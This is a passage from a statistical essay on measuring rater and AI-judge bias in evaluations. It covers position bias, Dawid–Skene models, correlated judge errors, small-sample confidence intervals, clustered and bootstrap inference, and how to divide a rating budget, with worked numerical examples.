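Raters who compare two answers may favour the one in a particular position. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, measures this preference with c, which in pairwise choices describes a leaning towards one position instead of towards acceptance. In one of the study's two tasks, GPT-5 had almost no such leaning, with a c of 0.02. Its position preferences were much weaker than GPT-4's.

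Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that showing a pair in both orders separates position bias from preference. BayesJudge is a statistical model that combines the pairwise verdicts of people and AI judges. For answers X and Y, let θ be the strength of a judge's preference for X, and β the judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first. The log of the odds that the judge chooses X over Y is

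2θ + 2β when X comes first

2θ − 2β when X comes second

Adding the two equations and dividing by 4 gives θ. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. Suppose that, leaving ties aside, a judge chooses X 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so θ is 0.45 and β is 0.25. Without position bias, the judge would choose X 71% of the time. If we had seen only the choices with X first, the 80% could have come from a strong preference for X, a strong preference for the first position, or some of both.

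This method doesn't need an expert, because an answer's position shouldn't matter, whichever answer is better. But θ contains every preference that stays the same when the answers are swapped, including any bias towards long or confident answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to length. However, the longer answer is longer in either order, so swapping alone can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality.

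The proof also assumes that the probabilities are known. A single pair of verdicts doesn't provide them, so an estimate has to combine many pairs. In a simulation with 800 training pairs, Zhang and colleagues set one AI judge's β to 2.0, but their program estimated 1.40. With that many pairs, random error is unlikely to explain the gap, and the program's approximations are a likelier cause. On real news summaries, the program found that one AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, very strongly preferred the second position. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs.

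Zhang and colleagues swapped the order only for AI judges. People may remember a pair and repeat their verdict when they see it again in the other order, so a laboratory would do better to show each order to a random half of the raters. The difference between the halves estimates the raters' shared position bias. To estimate one rater's bias, the laboratory can randomise the order of every pair and count how often the rater chooses the first answer. Ignoring ties, a rater without position bias should do so about half the time. With 50 pairs, the typical chance error is 7 percentage points, so a rater who chooses the first answer 60% of the time may have no position bias.

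### Estimating matrices without expert verdicts

When an expert has judged every answer, estimating a rater's confusion matrix only requires counting. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the matrices when nobody knows the true verdicts. It is a latent class method, like Hui and Walter's, but it handles any number of raters and categories. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the model and provide software for it. The calculation goes back and forth between verdicts and matrices:

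1. Guess the true verdict on each answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count each rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Count the matrices again with these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose half of all answers are good, and A and C accept an answer that B rejects. The current matrices are:

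| Rater | Accepts good answers | Accepts bad answers | Verdict on this answer | Effect on the odds that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Accept | 0.80/0.40 = 2 |
| B | 95% | 10% | Reject | 0.05/0.90 = 0.056 |
| C | 70% | 50% | Accept | 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 |

The odds that the answer is good start at 1 to 1. Multiplying them by the three effects gives odds of 0.156, or a probability of 13%. B's rejection outweighs the two acceptances because B rarely rejects a good answer. In step 4, this answer counts as 0.13 of a good answer and 0.87 of a bad one in every rater's matrix.

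With few answers, this procedure often produces probability estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible. Their Bayesian version adds a prior, which by default is worth roughly eight imaginary answers per category, 60% of them judged correctly. If a rater has accepted 10 of 10 answers known to be good, the prior lowers the estimated acceptance rate from 100% to (10 + 4.8)/(10 + 8), or about 82%.

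The Dawid–Skene model can work well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose error rates depended on the true category. With three labels per item, the model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority vote recovered 79.4%. Majority vote can't account for an annotator who makes one kind of mistake more often than another. But the simulated annotators made their mistakes independently given the true label, as the model assumes.

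*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the model on the verdicts of nine real AI judges, whose errors were correlated. The model did better than majority vote on only one of four datasets, and on one of the others its accuracy was 70.7%, against 72.0% for majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Of these, 22 were ambiguous, with fewer than half of the human annotators agreeing on any one label. The annotators agreed more clearly on the other 29.

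### When most raters share an error

Like other latent class methods, the Dawid–Skene model treats a shared error as the truth. With the 30 fluent bad answers, the majority vote in step 1 labels 70 answers as good, so every rater's matrix looks perfect in step 2. The calculation then stops and gives a shared bias of zero instead of +0.30.

Adding raters who make the same mistake increases the model's confidence. Each acceptance from a rater like A doubles the odds that an answer is good, so ten acceptances turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If all ten raters were misled by the same fluent prose, the last nine acceptances added no information. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which assume independent judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. In their own method, they consider both the possibility that the label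 is right and the possibility that a shared bias supports a wrong one, and look for evidence that can distinguish the two. Asking similar judges to check the same label again may not provide that evidence.

The loss of information can be large even when errors are only weakly correlated. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard approximation is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

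*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families and prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Human raters may have a higher or lower correlation, but measuring it requires answers whose correct verdicts are known.

Expert verdicts on some of the answers can remove the circularity, depending on how the laboratory uses them. Suppose an expert judges a random 20 of the 100 answers and finds 8 good, 6 fluent but bad and 6 obviously bad, the same proportions as in the full set. The raters accepted all 8 good answers and 6 of the 12 bad ones. Counting only these 20 answers gives the correct matrix, with 100% of good answers and 50% of bad ones accepted.

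It is safer to estimate bias from the expert-labelled answers alone. If the laboratory instead fixes the 20 expert verdicts and fits the Dawid–Skene model to all 100 answers, the estimate for bad answers falls from 50% to about 17%, and the estimated shared bias falls from +0.30 to +0.06. The model treats the four raters as independent, so it assigns almost no probability to all four accepting the same bad answer by mistake. It therefore labels as good almost all of the 56 accepted answers that have no expert verdict, and these labels outweigh the 20 expert verdicts.

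The expert should also judge a random sample, since a sample of disputed answers would contain none of the fluent bad ones.

### BayesJudge and panels of two to eight raters

BayesJudge extends the Dawid–Skene approach to pairs that have no single correct verdict. For each pair, the model estimates the probabilities that X is better, that Y is better, and that they tie. (Raters must be free to answer "tie", because forced choices hide how often two answers are equally good.) Each human rater forms a verdict according to these probabilities, then reports it according to the rater's own confusion matrix. Each AI judge has a position bias instead of a matrix.

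After each pair, the model takes the verdict it estimates to be most probable as true and adds each rater's report to the matching row of that rater's matrix. A variant that divided each report among the rows by probability, as Dawid and Skene do, had an error more than six times as large in simulations. As in the earlier models, the "true" verdict is an inferred consensus, so it can include an error that most raters share.

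In a simulation with two human raters and two AI judges, the estimated human matrices were off by only about two percentage points per cell. Zhang and colleagues describe one simulated human as a novice who chooses X too often, but the matrix they list for this novice treats X and Y alike and is systematically biased only towards ties. The simulation therefore provides little evidence that the model can detect a moderate human preference for one answer, though the model did correctly identify an extra rater who always chose X.

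Zhang and colleagues used real human ratings from SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They selected 1,000 pairs of summaries and treated the summary that a rater scored higher on average as that rater's choice. A rater's constant leniency mostly cancels out in such comparisons, so the test measures differences in what people prefer.

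The full panel produced two kinds of matrix. Experts matched the inferred verdict 57% to 76% of the time, depending on the expert and the verdict. Crowdworkers matched it 44% to 54% of the time for ties and 34% to 42% for the other verdicts. One crowdworker often preferred the summary that the model considered worse. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis with smaller panels, always including GPT-4o-mini as an AI judge:

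| Raters | Experts | Crowdworkers | Inferred matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Barely distinguishable |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Crowdworkers' pattern appears; expert's remains unclear |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Groups visibly distinct |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | Groups visibly distinct |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs at least two raters of each type. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody knows the true matrices of these eight people, so the estimates can't be checked for accuracy. The researchers judged the separation largely by eye, from plots of the matrices, and give no figures for the gap between the groups. They also report no repeat draws, so a different pair of experts might have looked less distinct. Going from four raters to six added both an expert and a crowdworker, so we can't tell which addition mattered.

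Their suggested interpretation of the matrices, that crowdworkers call a tie when they are unsure, is also doubtful. Nobody in this dataset chose a tie; a tie only means that a rater's average scores for two summaries were equal. Ties also make up a smaller share of the crowdworkers' verdicts (13.9%) than of the experts' (15.9%).

### How an AI judge changed the consensus

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict the verdicts of a rater it had not seen on those pairs, using the other raters' verdicts. They estimated the confusion matrices once from human verdicts alone and once with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts added. For the predictions themselves they used only human verdicts in both cases, so any difference had to come from the matrices:

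| Verdicts used to estimate the matrices | Experts' verdicts predicted correctly | Crowdworkers' verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| People and GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 43.3% |

Without GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the five crowdworkers outvoted the three experts, and the inferred consensus followed the crowdworkers. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were closer to the experts', and adding them moved the consensus to the experts' side. An AI judge that agreed more with the crowdworkers would presumably have strengthened their majority instead.

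A laboratory that measured the crowdworkers' bias against this consensus would have found them fairly accurate before the AI judge was added and much less accurate afterwards, even though no crowdworker had changed a verdict. If the laboratory has already chosen the experts as the standard, it can skip inferring a consensus and compute each crowdworker's confusion matrix directly against the experts' verdicts.

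## How precise is a bias estimate from two to ten raters?

The four raters in the running example have a mean signed error of +0.8. The precision of that estimate depends on which raters it is meant to describe. If the laboratory will only ever use A, B, C and D, their 200 ratings determine the bias fairly well. If the four stand for everyone the laboratory might hire, it has a sample of only four people, and their ratings are compatible with a shared bias anywhere from close to zero to 1.5 points.

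### Fixed and random raters

When the raters are fixed, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of answers and the noise in individual ratings. The 200 signed errors have a standard deviation of 2.05. If they are independent, the standard error of their mean is 2.05/√200, or 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

When the raters are random, a different four people would have had different leniencies, so the calculation uses one number per rater. The means +1.4, +0.2, +0.9 and +0.7 have a standard deviation of 0.50, and the standard error of their average is 0.50/√4, or 0.25. A standard deviation estimated from four numbers is itself uncertain, which makes the usual multiplier of 1.96 too small. The t distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of raters) gives 3.18 instead:

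0.8 ± 3.18 × 0.248 = 0.01 to 1.59

This interval is almost three times as wide as the first. It treats the 50 answers as fixed, so it concerns the scores other raters would give to these same answers. The laboratory might also want to predict the mean signed error of the next person it hires. That is harder, because one person's leniency isn't averaged with that of other raters.

| Question | 95% interval |
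|---|---|
| What is the average bias of these four raters on answers like these? | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| What is the average bias of raters like them on these 50 answers? | 0.01 to 1.59 |
| What mean signed error will the next rater have on these 50 answers? | −1.0 to 2.6 |

The first interval assumes that the raters share no errors on particular answers. If they share a quarter of their error variance (1 out of 4), the interval widens to 0.4–1.2.

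A laboratory whose four raters do all its rating can use the first row, but a researcher who writes that people overrate AI answers needs the second. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, in human evaluation of AI, p-values rose when the analysis kept track of each rater's behaviour across items. Ignoring this behaviour can therefore make results look more certain than they are.

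Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, shows how much the choice of raters can matter when there are nine. Nine forensic psychologists each assigned 40 computer-modified images of adolescents to one of five stages of physical development. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 62.9%. The standard error due to the choice of images was 4.6 percentage points, and that due to the choice of psychologists was 5.5. The 95% interval was 53.6% to 72.1% for these nine psychologists and 48.2% to 77.5% for psychologists like them in general, so only the first interval excludes 50%. Leaving out one psychologist would have raised the agreement to 69.4%, and leaving out another would have lowered it to 60.0%.

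Gwet used a multiplier of about 2 for both intervals, which is too small for nine raters and makes the intervals too narrow. In his simulation, intervals of this kind worked with as few as five raters and 20 items. However, every simulated rater had the same ability, and the five came from a population of only 20. Real raters usually differ more and come from a larger population.

Radiologists face the same choice in multi-reader studies, in which several of them interpret the same scans, for example with and without help from software. If the analysis treats readers as fixed, the result applies only to the radiologists who took part. A hospital considering buying the software wants to know about its own radiologists, so it needs an analysis that treats readers as random. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published a method in 1992 that treats both readers and patients as random.

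### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose k raters and m experts all score the same n answers. If all the sources of error are independent, the variance of the estimated shared bias is

variance = L/k + C/n + U/(k × n) + S/m + N/(m × n)

| Term | Source of the uncertainty | Size in the running example | Do more answers reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/k | Differences in leniency between raters | 0.167/4 = 0.042 | No |
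| C/n | Item errors common to all raters | 0, because the answers are fixed | Yes |
| U/(k × n) | Rater-by-item error and occasion noise | 4/200 = 0.020 | Yes |
| S/m | Differences in leniency between experts | Unknown with one expert | No |
| N/(m × n) | Noise in single expert scores | Small with 50 answers | Yes |

The first and third terms add to 0.062, and the square root of that is 0.25, the same as the standard error calculated from the rater means. The 0.167 is the square of 0.41, the standard deviation of leniency from the mixed-effects model. If the same four people scored 5,000 answers instead of 50, the third term would fall almost to zero, but the standard error would fall only to 0.20.

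The expert terms are easy to overlook because the data from one expert contain no trace of S. If the laboratory has decided that this expert *is* the standard, S doesn't matter. If she stands for experts in general, it can be the largest term in the formula. Suppose the laboratory knows from earlier projects that experts' leniencies have a standard deviation of 0.4, so S is 0.16. With one expert, the standard error becomes

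√(0.062 + 0.16) = 0.47

and with four experts who each score every answer it becomes √(0.062 + 0.04), or 0.32. With a standard error of 0.47, even the multiplier 1.96 gives an interval from −0.1 to 1.7, so the data no longer show that raters are more generous than experts in general. Noise in the expert's single scores matters much less. With a variance of 0.6, it would add 0.6/50 = 0.012 to the variance and raise the standard error from 0.47 to 0.48.

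The formula leaves out any error that all experts share. No number of raters, answers or experts reduces that.

### From two raters to ten

The t interval narrows quickly at first, because each additional rater reduces both the standard error and the multiplier. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval in units of the standard deviation of the rater means. The last column gives the 95% interval for that standard deviation, in multiples of its estimate.

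| Raters | Multiplier | Half-width for the shared bias | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 0.69 to 1.8 |

If the standard deviation of the rater means is 0.5, the estimate is good to within about 4.5 points with two raters, 1.2 with three, 0.6 with five and 0.4 with ten. The scale runs only from 0 to 10, so two raters reveal almost nothing about other raters' bias.

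With few raters, the width of the interval also depends on luck. If the laboratory had employed only A and D, whose means are +1.4 and +0.7, the interval would run from −3.4 to 5.5. With only C and D, at +0.9 and +0.7, it would run from −0.5 to 2.1. The second pair looks much more informative only because C and D happened to have similar means.

For the four raters, the standard deviation of the means is 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 1.85. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.08 gives an interval from 0 to 1.8 for the standard deviation of *leniency*. The earlier estimate of 0.41 is therefore compatible with raters who don't differ in leniency at all and with raters who typically differ from the shared bias by almost two points.

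These intervals depend on two assumptions. The first is that the rater means follow a normal distribution. Averaging over 50 answers makes the noise in each mean roughly normal, but leniency may not be normally distributed across raters. Suppose nine raters in ten are accurate and the tenth gives almost every answer full marks. A pool of four has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of containing no very lenient raters. Its four means would then be close together, and the interval would be narrow and probably too low. The intervals for the standard deviation are especially sensitive to this assumption.

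The second assumption is that the raters are a random sample from the population the conclusion is about, which is rarely true. Laboratories ask colleagues, recruit through one agency or keep the people who passed a test. If all four raters come from an agency that trains its staff to be encouraging, their means may be close together and well above those of raters from other agencies. The t interval reflects only the variation from sampling raters within that agency. It doesn't account for differences between agencies, which matter for a conclusion about raters from all agencies, because the laboratory has sampled only one agency.

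### A simulation with two, three and five raters

Estimating how much raters differ is harder than estimating their average. In *Comparing Hyperprior Distributions to Estimate Variance Components for Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2020) tested how well these differences can be estimated in very small pools, simulating two, three or five raters who all scored the same 30 people. The variance between the people and the variance of the remaining noise were both 0.5. The leniency variance was either 0.01 or 0.04, so the raters differed little, which might be true of well-trained raters. In the running example, leniency variance is about 4% of the noise variance, between the study's settings of 2% and 8%.

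They analysed the data with a Bayesian mixed-effects model, which needs a prior distribution for the standard deviation of leniency. One prior was uniform, with every value from zero to half the score range equally likely. Another was a *half-t* distribution, which makes small values more likely but allows large ones. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination of settings, 18,000 in total.

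| Raters | Estimated standard deviation of leniency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Biased in every setting | Poor coverage |
| 3 | Unbiased if the most probable value serves as the estimate | About 95% coverage |
| 5 | Unbiased if the most probable value serves as the estimate | About 95% coverage |

*Coverage* is the share of simulated studies in which the interval contains the true value. The intervals in the table run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the model's probability distribution. Another common type of interval, which contains the most probable values, was too wide for the leniency standard deviation. With few raters, using the distribution's mean as the point estimate severely overestimated how much the raters differed, because a long tail of large values pulls the mean upwards.

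The half-t prior led to less bias than the uniform one, but ten Hove and colleagues found that adding a few raters helped more than changing the prior. They advise using at least three raters, which is the minimum for a usable estimate and doesn't guarantee a precise one. Even with five raters, the model's uncertainty estimates were considerably too high. An interval with perfect coverage can still be too wide to support a conclusion.

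The simulation provides little information about the shared bias, because its measures of success were the leniency standard deviation and the reliability of the scores. It also drew all leniencies from a normal distribution, so results would probably be worse for real pools that contain one very unusual rater.

### What a prior adds

With two raters, the only information about differences in leniency is the gap between two means. The rest comes from the prior, even if the researcher regards it as neutral. On a scale from 0 to 10, the uniform prior covers standard deviations of leniency from 0 to 5, so it gives values above 1 a probability of 80%, although raters that far apart would be unusual. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that the uniform prior produces a valid probability distribution only with at least three raters. They also rejected the inverse-gamma distribution, another popular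 choice, because its arbitrary settings have too much influence when raters differ little.

An *informative* prior brings in knowledge from outside the study. Suppose the laboratory has records of 20 earlier raters, who each scored 50 similar answers. Their means provide 19 degrees of freedom for estimating how much rater means vary, while the current four provide three. If the two groups come from the same population, the laboratory can combine them:

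variance of rater means = (19 × earlier variance + 3 × 0.247) / 22

The multiplier for 22 degrees of freedom is 2.07 instead of 3.18. The estimated bias stays at +0.8 because the laboratory uses the earlier raters only to judge how much people vary, not how generous they are on average. Judging that variation only requires comparing raters with one another, so the earlier raters' scores are useful even if nobody recorded an expert reference for the answers they scored.

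| Variance of the earlier raters' means | 95% interval for the shared bias |
|---|---|
| No earlier raters | 0.01 to 1.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 to 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 to 1.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 to 1.57 |

The earlier raters have a weight of 19/22, or 86%, in this estimate of the variance. If they were trained employees and the current four are crowdworkers, the interval from 0.44 to 1.16 is based mostly on how much employees vary, and the four new means have too little weight to correct much of the error.

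A prior on the shared bias itself can shift the estimate as well as narrow the interval. Suppose the laboratory's prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. This equals the standard error from the four raters, so the prior counts about as much as the data, and the estimate falls from +0.8 to +0.4. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 would leave it at almost +0.8. Generally, the prior outweighs the data when its standard deviation is smaller than the standard error, which happens easily with two or three raters.

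With one expert, any estimate of S depends entirely on the prior. The standard deviation of 0.4 in the earlier calculation came from outside the study, and the 200 ratings cannot be used to check it. Researchers who rely on such a figure should repeat the calculation with other plausible values. At 0.2, for example, the standard error with one expert would be 0.32 instead of 0.47.

### Methods for few clusters

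Statisticians call a group of related observations a *cluster*, so each rater's 50 ratings form one cluster here. Economists have studied the problem of few clusters for decades, because a policy often affects only a few states or schools. Their standard tool is the cluster-robust standard error, which allows observations within a cluster to be correlated in any way but assumes that different clusters are independent.

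With few clusters, this standard error is usually too small. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) shows that the shortfall is roughly proportional to one over the number of clusters. It arises because the method measures errors around an estimate fitted to the same clusters. In the running example, this is like dividing the sum of the squared leniencies by four instead of three. Dividing by three solves the problem for an average of equally weighted raters, but regressions with unequal clusters need more complicated corrections.

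Even with a correct standard error, a laboratory that used the multiplier 1.96 would find a "significant" bias in 14% of studies with four unbiased raters, instead of the intended 5%. Standard practice is to use the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, as in the t-test on rater means. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a simulation with four groups in which a cluster-robust test rejected a true hypothesis 29.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test that ignored the groups rejected it less often, in 17.6% of samples.

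Unequal workloads also make the estimate less precise. If A supplies 140 of the 200 ratings and the other three raters supply 20 each, A's leniency dominates the average, and the variance due to leniency is as high as it would be with 1.9 equally weighted raters. Pesaran and Xie describe methods that base the degrees of freedom on such an effective number of clusters (here, raters). Their own correction improves the standard error in many settings, but it can produce a negative variance when one group in a comparison has only two or four clusters.

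*Network Cluster-Robust Inference* (2021) explains that several methods work with a single estimate from each cluster. The simplest is the t-test on rater means. A *sign-change test* assumes that rater means are distributed symmetrically around the true shared bias, but not that they are normally distributed. If that bias were zero, each of the four means could just as well have had the opposite sign. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the signs. All four observed means are positive, and only the all-negative assignment is as extreme, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

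With four raters, the sign-change test can't give a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125, however large their bias. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six raters; with six, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. The t-test gives 0.048 for the same four means only because it assumes that leniency is normally distributed. A reader who doubts that assumption can still use the range from the lowest to the highest mean, 0.2 to 1.4, as an 87.5% interval, but the sign-change test can't provide a 95% interval for four raters.

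### Bootstraps and leave-one-rater-out checks

A *cluster bootstrap* simulates new samples by picking clusters from the data at random, with replacement. In the running example, each draw picks four raters from A to D, perhaps A, A, C and D, and averages their biases. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, a range roughly half as wide as the t interval. Every draw comes from the same four people, so it can't include anyone more lenient than A or more severe than B. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026) also reports that resampling whole clusters performs poorly in simulations when there are few of them.

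The *wild cluster bootstrap* assumes that the hypothesis under test is true, keeps every cluster, and multiplies all the errors in each cluster by either +1 or −1, chosen at random. It then counts how often the artificial data give a t-value at least as large as the real one. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating* (2026) used it to check a result about language models from 22 clusters of one task each. The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion.

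With four raters and a simple average, however, the wild cluster bootstrap is identical to the sign-change test and has the same 16 possibilities. Pesaran and Xie note that using six multipliers instead of two improves its performance with 12 or fewer clusters. This raises the number of possibilities to 1,296 but adds no information about other raters. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the method also seems to require clusters of similar composition to be valid when there are few of them. A crossed design meets this condition because every rater scores the same answers, but a linked design may not.

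Leave-one-rater-out checks repeat the analysis without each rater in turn:

| Rater left out | Estimated shared bias | 95% interval from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.30 to 1.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.10 to 1.90 |
| C | 0.77 | −0.73 to 2.26 |
| D | 0.83 | −0.66 to 2.33 |

The estimate stays between 0.6 and 1.0, so no single rater accounts for it. But three of the four intervals include zero, which the original interval, from 0.01 to 1.59, barely excluded. The check can detect an influential rater, but it doesn't show how people outside the pool would rate.

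The *jackknife* also calculates a standard error from these four estimates. It adds up their squared distances from their average, multiplies the sum by (k − 1)/k and takes the square root. Here the product is 0.0822 × 3/4 = 0.062, and its square root is 0.25, the same as before. For a simple average, the jackknife therefore adds nothing to the t-test. It is more useful for complicated statistics that have no simple formula for the standard error. Pesaran and Xie report that tests with jackknife standard errors are often more reliable than tests with the usual cluster-robust ones.

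| Method for the four raters | Result |
|---|---|
| All 200 ratings treated as independent | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| t interval from the rater means | 0.01 to 1.59 |
| Jackknife with the t multiplier | 0.01 to 1.59 |
| Sign-change test | p = 0.125 |

A laboratory with a crossed design should report the t interval as its main result, along with every rater's mean, so that readers can see the values the interval is calculated from.

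### Ten chemists and an AI system

Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, tested SynthEx, an AI system that plans how to make complicated molecules from simple ingredients. Ten chemists rated 148 key steps, some from SynthEx and some from published syntheses, without knowing which were which. They scored each step from 1 to 5 on feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality, giving 1,040 ratings. Generosity towards all the steps cancels out when SynthEx's scores are compared with those of the published syntheses, but a preference for one source does not, and the strength of that preference can differ between raters.

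The study summarises each comparison with *Cliff's delta*. This is the probability that a random SynthEx step has a higher mean score than a random published step, minus the probability that it has a lower one. A value of 0 means no difference, and negative values favour the published steps. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that ratings from one chemist are not independent, and they used a cluster bootstrap over the ten raters. They also list what happens to delta when each rater is left out, which is enough to calculate jackknife intervals with the t multiplier for nine degrees of freedom:

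| Quality | Cliff's delta | Bootstrap interval | Jackknife interval | Delta with one rater left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | −0.01 | −0.09 to +0.08 | −0.16 to +0.14 | −0.03 to +0.06 |
| Strategic value | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.26 to −0.03 | −0.17 to −0.11 |
| Elegance | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.03 | −0.29 to +0.11 | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| Overall quality | −0.09 | −0.14 to +0.01 | −0.19 to +0.01 | −0.11 to −0.05 |

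Strategic value is the only quality with a clear difference, and that difference stays negative whichever chemist is left out. Testing four qualities creates four chances of a false alarm, so Armstrong and colleagues also report a wider interval that corrects for this, from −0.24 to −0.01. The corresponding jackknife interval, from −0.30 to +0.02, just includes zero, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the bootstrap suggests.

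The feasibility result raises the opposite problem, because the study's main claim is that SynthEx's steps are comparable to published ones, and an interval that is too narrow makes that claim look stronger than it is. The jackknife interval includes a difference in feasibility nearly twice as large as the bootstrap interval does. About three-quarters of the jackknife variance comes from a single chemist, R08, and removing R08 changes delta from −0.01 to +0.06. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that no result depends materially on any one rater. That is fair for strategic value, but R08 also accounts for most of the apparent difference in elegance, which shrinks from −0.09 to −0.03 when R08 is removed. Cliff's delta depends on the order of the steps' mean scores, and one rater can reverse many close comparisons, so the jackknife may exaggerate the uncertainty here. With only ten raters and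 one of them this influential, neither interval is very dependable.

The ten chemists also came from only three research groups, all with members among the study's authors. On strategic value, one group clearly favoured the published steps, with a delta of −0.20, while the other two had deltas of +0.01 and +0.02. If chemists in the same group share a taste in syntheses, the ratings should be clustered by group, and there are only three clusters. The three deltas average −0.06, with a t interval from −0.37 to +0.25. The study's intervals for each group are probably too narrow, because they were computed by resampling single ratings rather than raters.

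All these intervals also treat the 148 steps as fixed, so they reflect how other chemists might judge the same steps but not the variation from choosing different molecules. The steps came from 47 molecules for which SynthEx had found a strategy similar to the published one, so even an analysis that treated items as random would apply only to such cases.

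## How should a fixed budget be divided among raters, answers and experts?

The estimated shared bias is +0.8 points, with a 95% interval of ±0.79 points. To narrow this interval in the next study, the laboratory can pay for more raters, more answers or more expert scores, and it can compare these options before spending anything. In generalizability theory, this comparison is called a *decision study*. Researchers estimate the variance components in a pilot, then use them to predict how precise other designs would be.

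*How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) gives the example of a project with videos of 600 children at play. In the pilot, six assistants each rate 20 of 60 videos, so every video gets two ratings. The pilot's variance components show whether one rating is enough for each remaining video, or whether the project needs more raters or better training.

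The laboratory's pilot gave a leniency variance of 0.167 and a noise variance of 4. For k raters who each score n answers, the predicted half-width is

half-width = t × √((0.167 + 4/n) / k)

where t is the multiplier for k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the four raters score 100 answers each instead of 50, the half-width falls only from 0.79 to about 0.72, at the cost of 200 extra ratings. If ten raters share the original 200 ratings, with 20 answers each, it falls to about 0.43. The standard error falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and the multiplier falls from 3.18 to 2.26.

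This prediction assumes that the new raters come from the same population as the old ones and are equally noisy, although someone who scores only 20 answers may still be learning for much of that time. It also treats the answers and the expert as fixed. Above all, it relies on the leniency variance, which a small pilot measures badly. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, analysed 280 schoolchildren's drawings, each of which three of eight raters had scored. Even with eight raters, the 95% interval for the leniency variance ran from 0.12 to 1.16. The laboratory should therefore repeat the calculation with other values:

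| Standard deviation of leniency | 4 raters, 50 answers each | 4 raters, 100 answers each | 10 raters, 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.41 (pilot estimate) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 0.78 |

Ten raters do at least as well as four in every row, with half as many ratings as the middle design. The pilot is too small to predict the half-width accurately but good enough to choose between these designs.

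*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses decision studies to plan evaluations with AI judges. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much, mostly because it repeated the same requests, would reduce it by only another 5%. Adding an AI judge only requires sending more requests, whereas adding a human rater requires recruiting and training someone.

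### The cost of another rater

Suppose recruiting and training one rater costs as much as f ratings. A study with k raters then costs k × (f + n). For a given budget, the standard error is smallest when each rater scores about

n = √(f × noise variance / leniency variance)

answers. In the running example the noise variance is 24 times the leniency variance. If a rater costs as much as 25 ratings, each should score about 24 answers. If a rater costs as much as 100 ratings, each should score about 49, which is almost exactly what the four raters did.

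The formula ignores the t multiplier, so it gives slightly too few raters. The next table includes the multiplier. Each column has the same total cost as the original study and shows the half-width, with the number of answers per rater in brackets.

| Raters | Recruitment and training free | Cost of 25 ratings per rater | Cost of 100 ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
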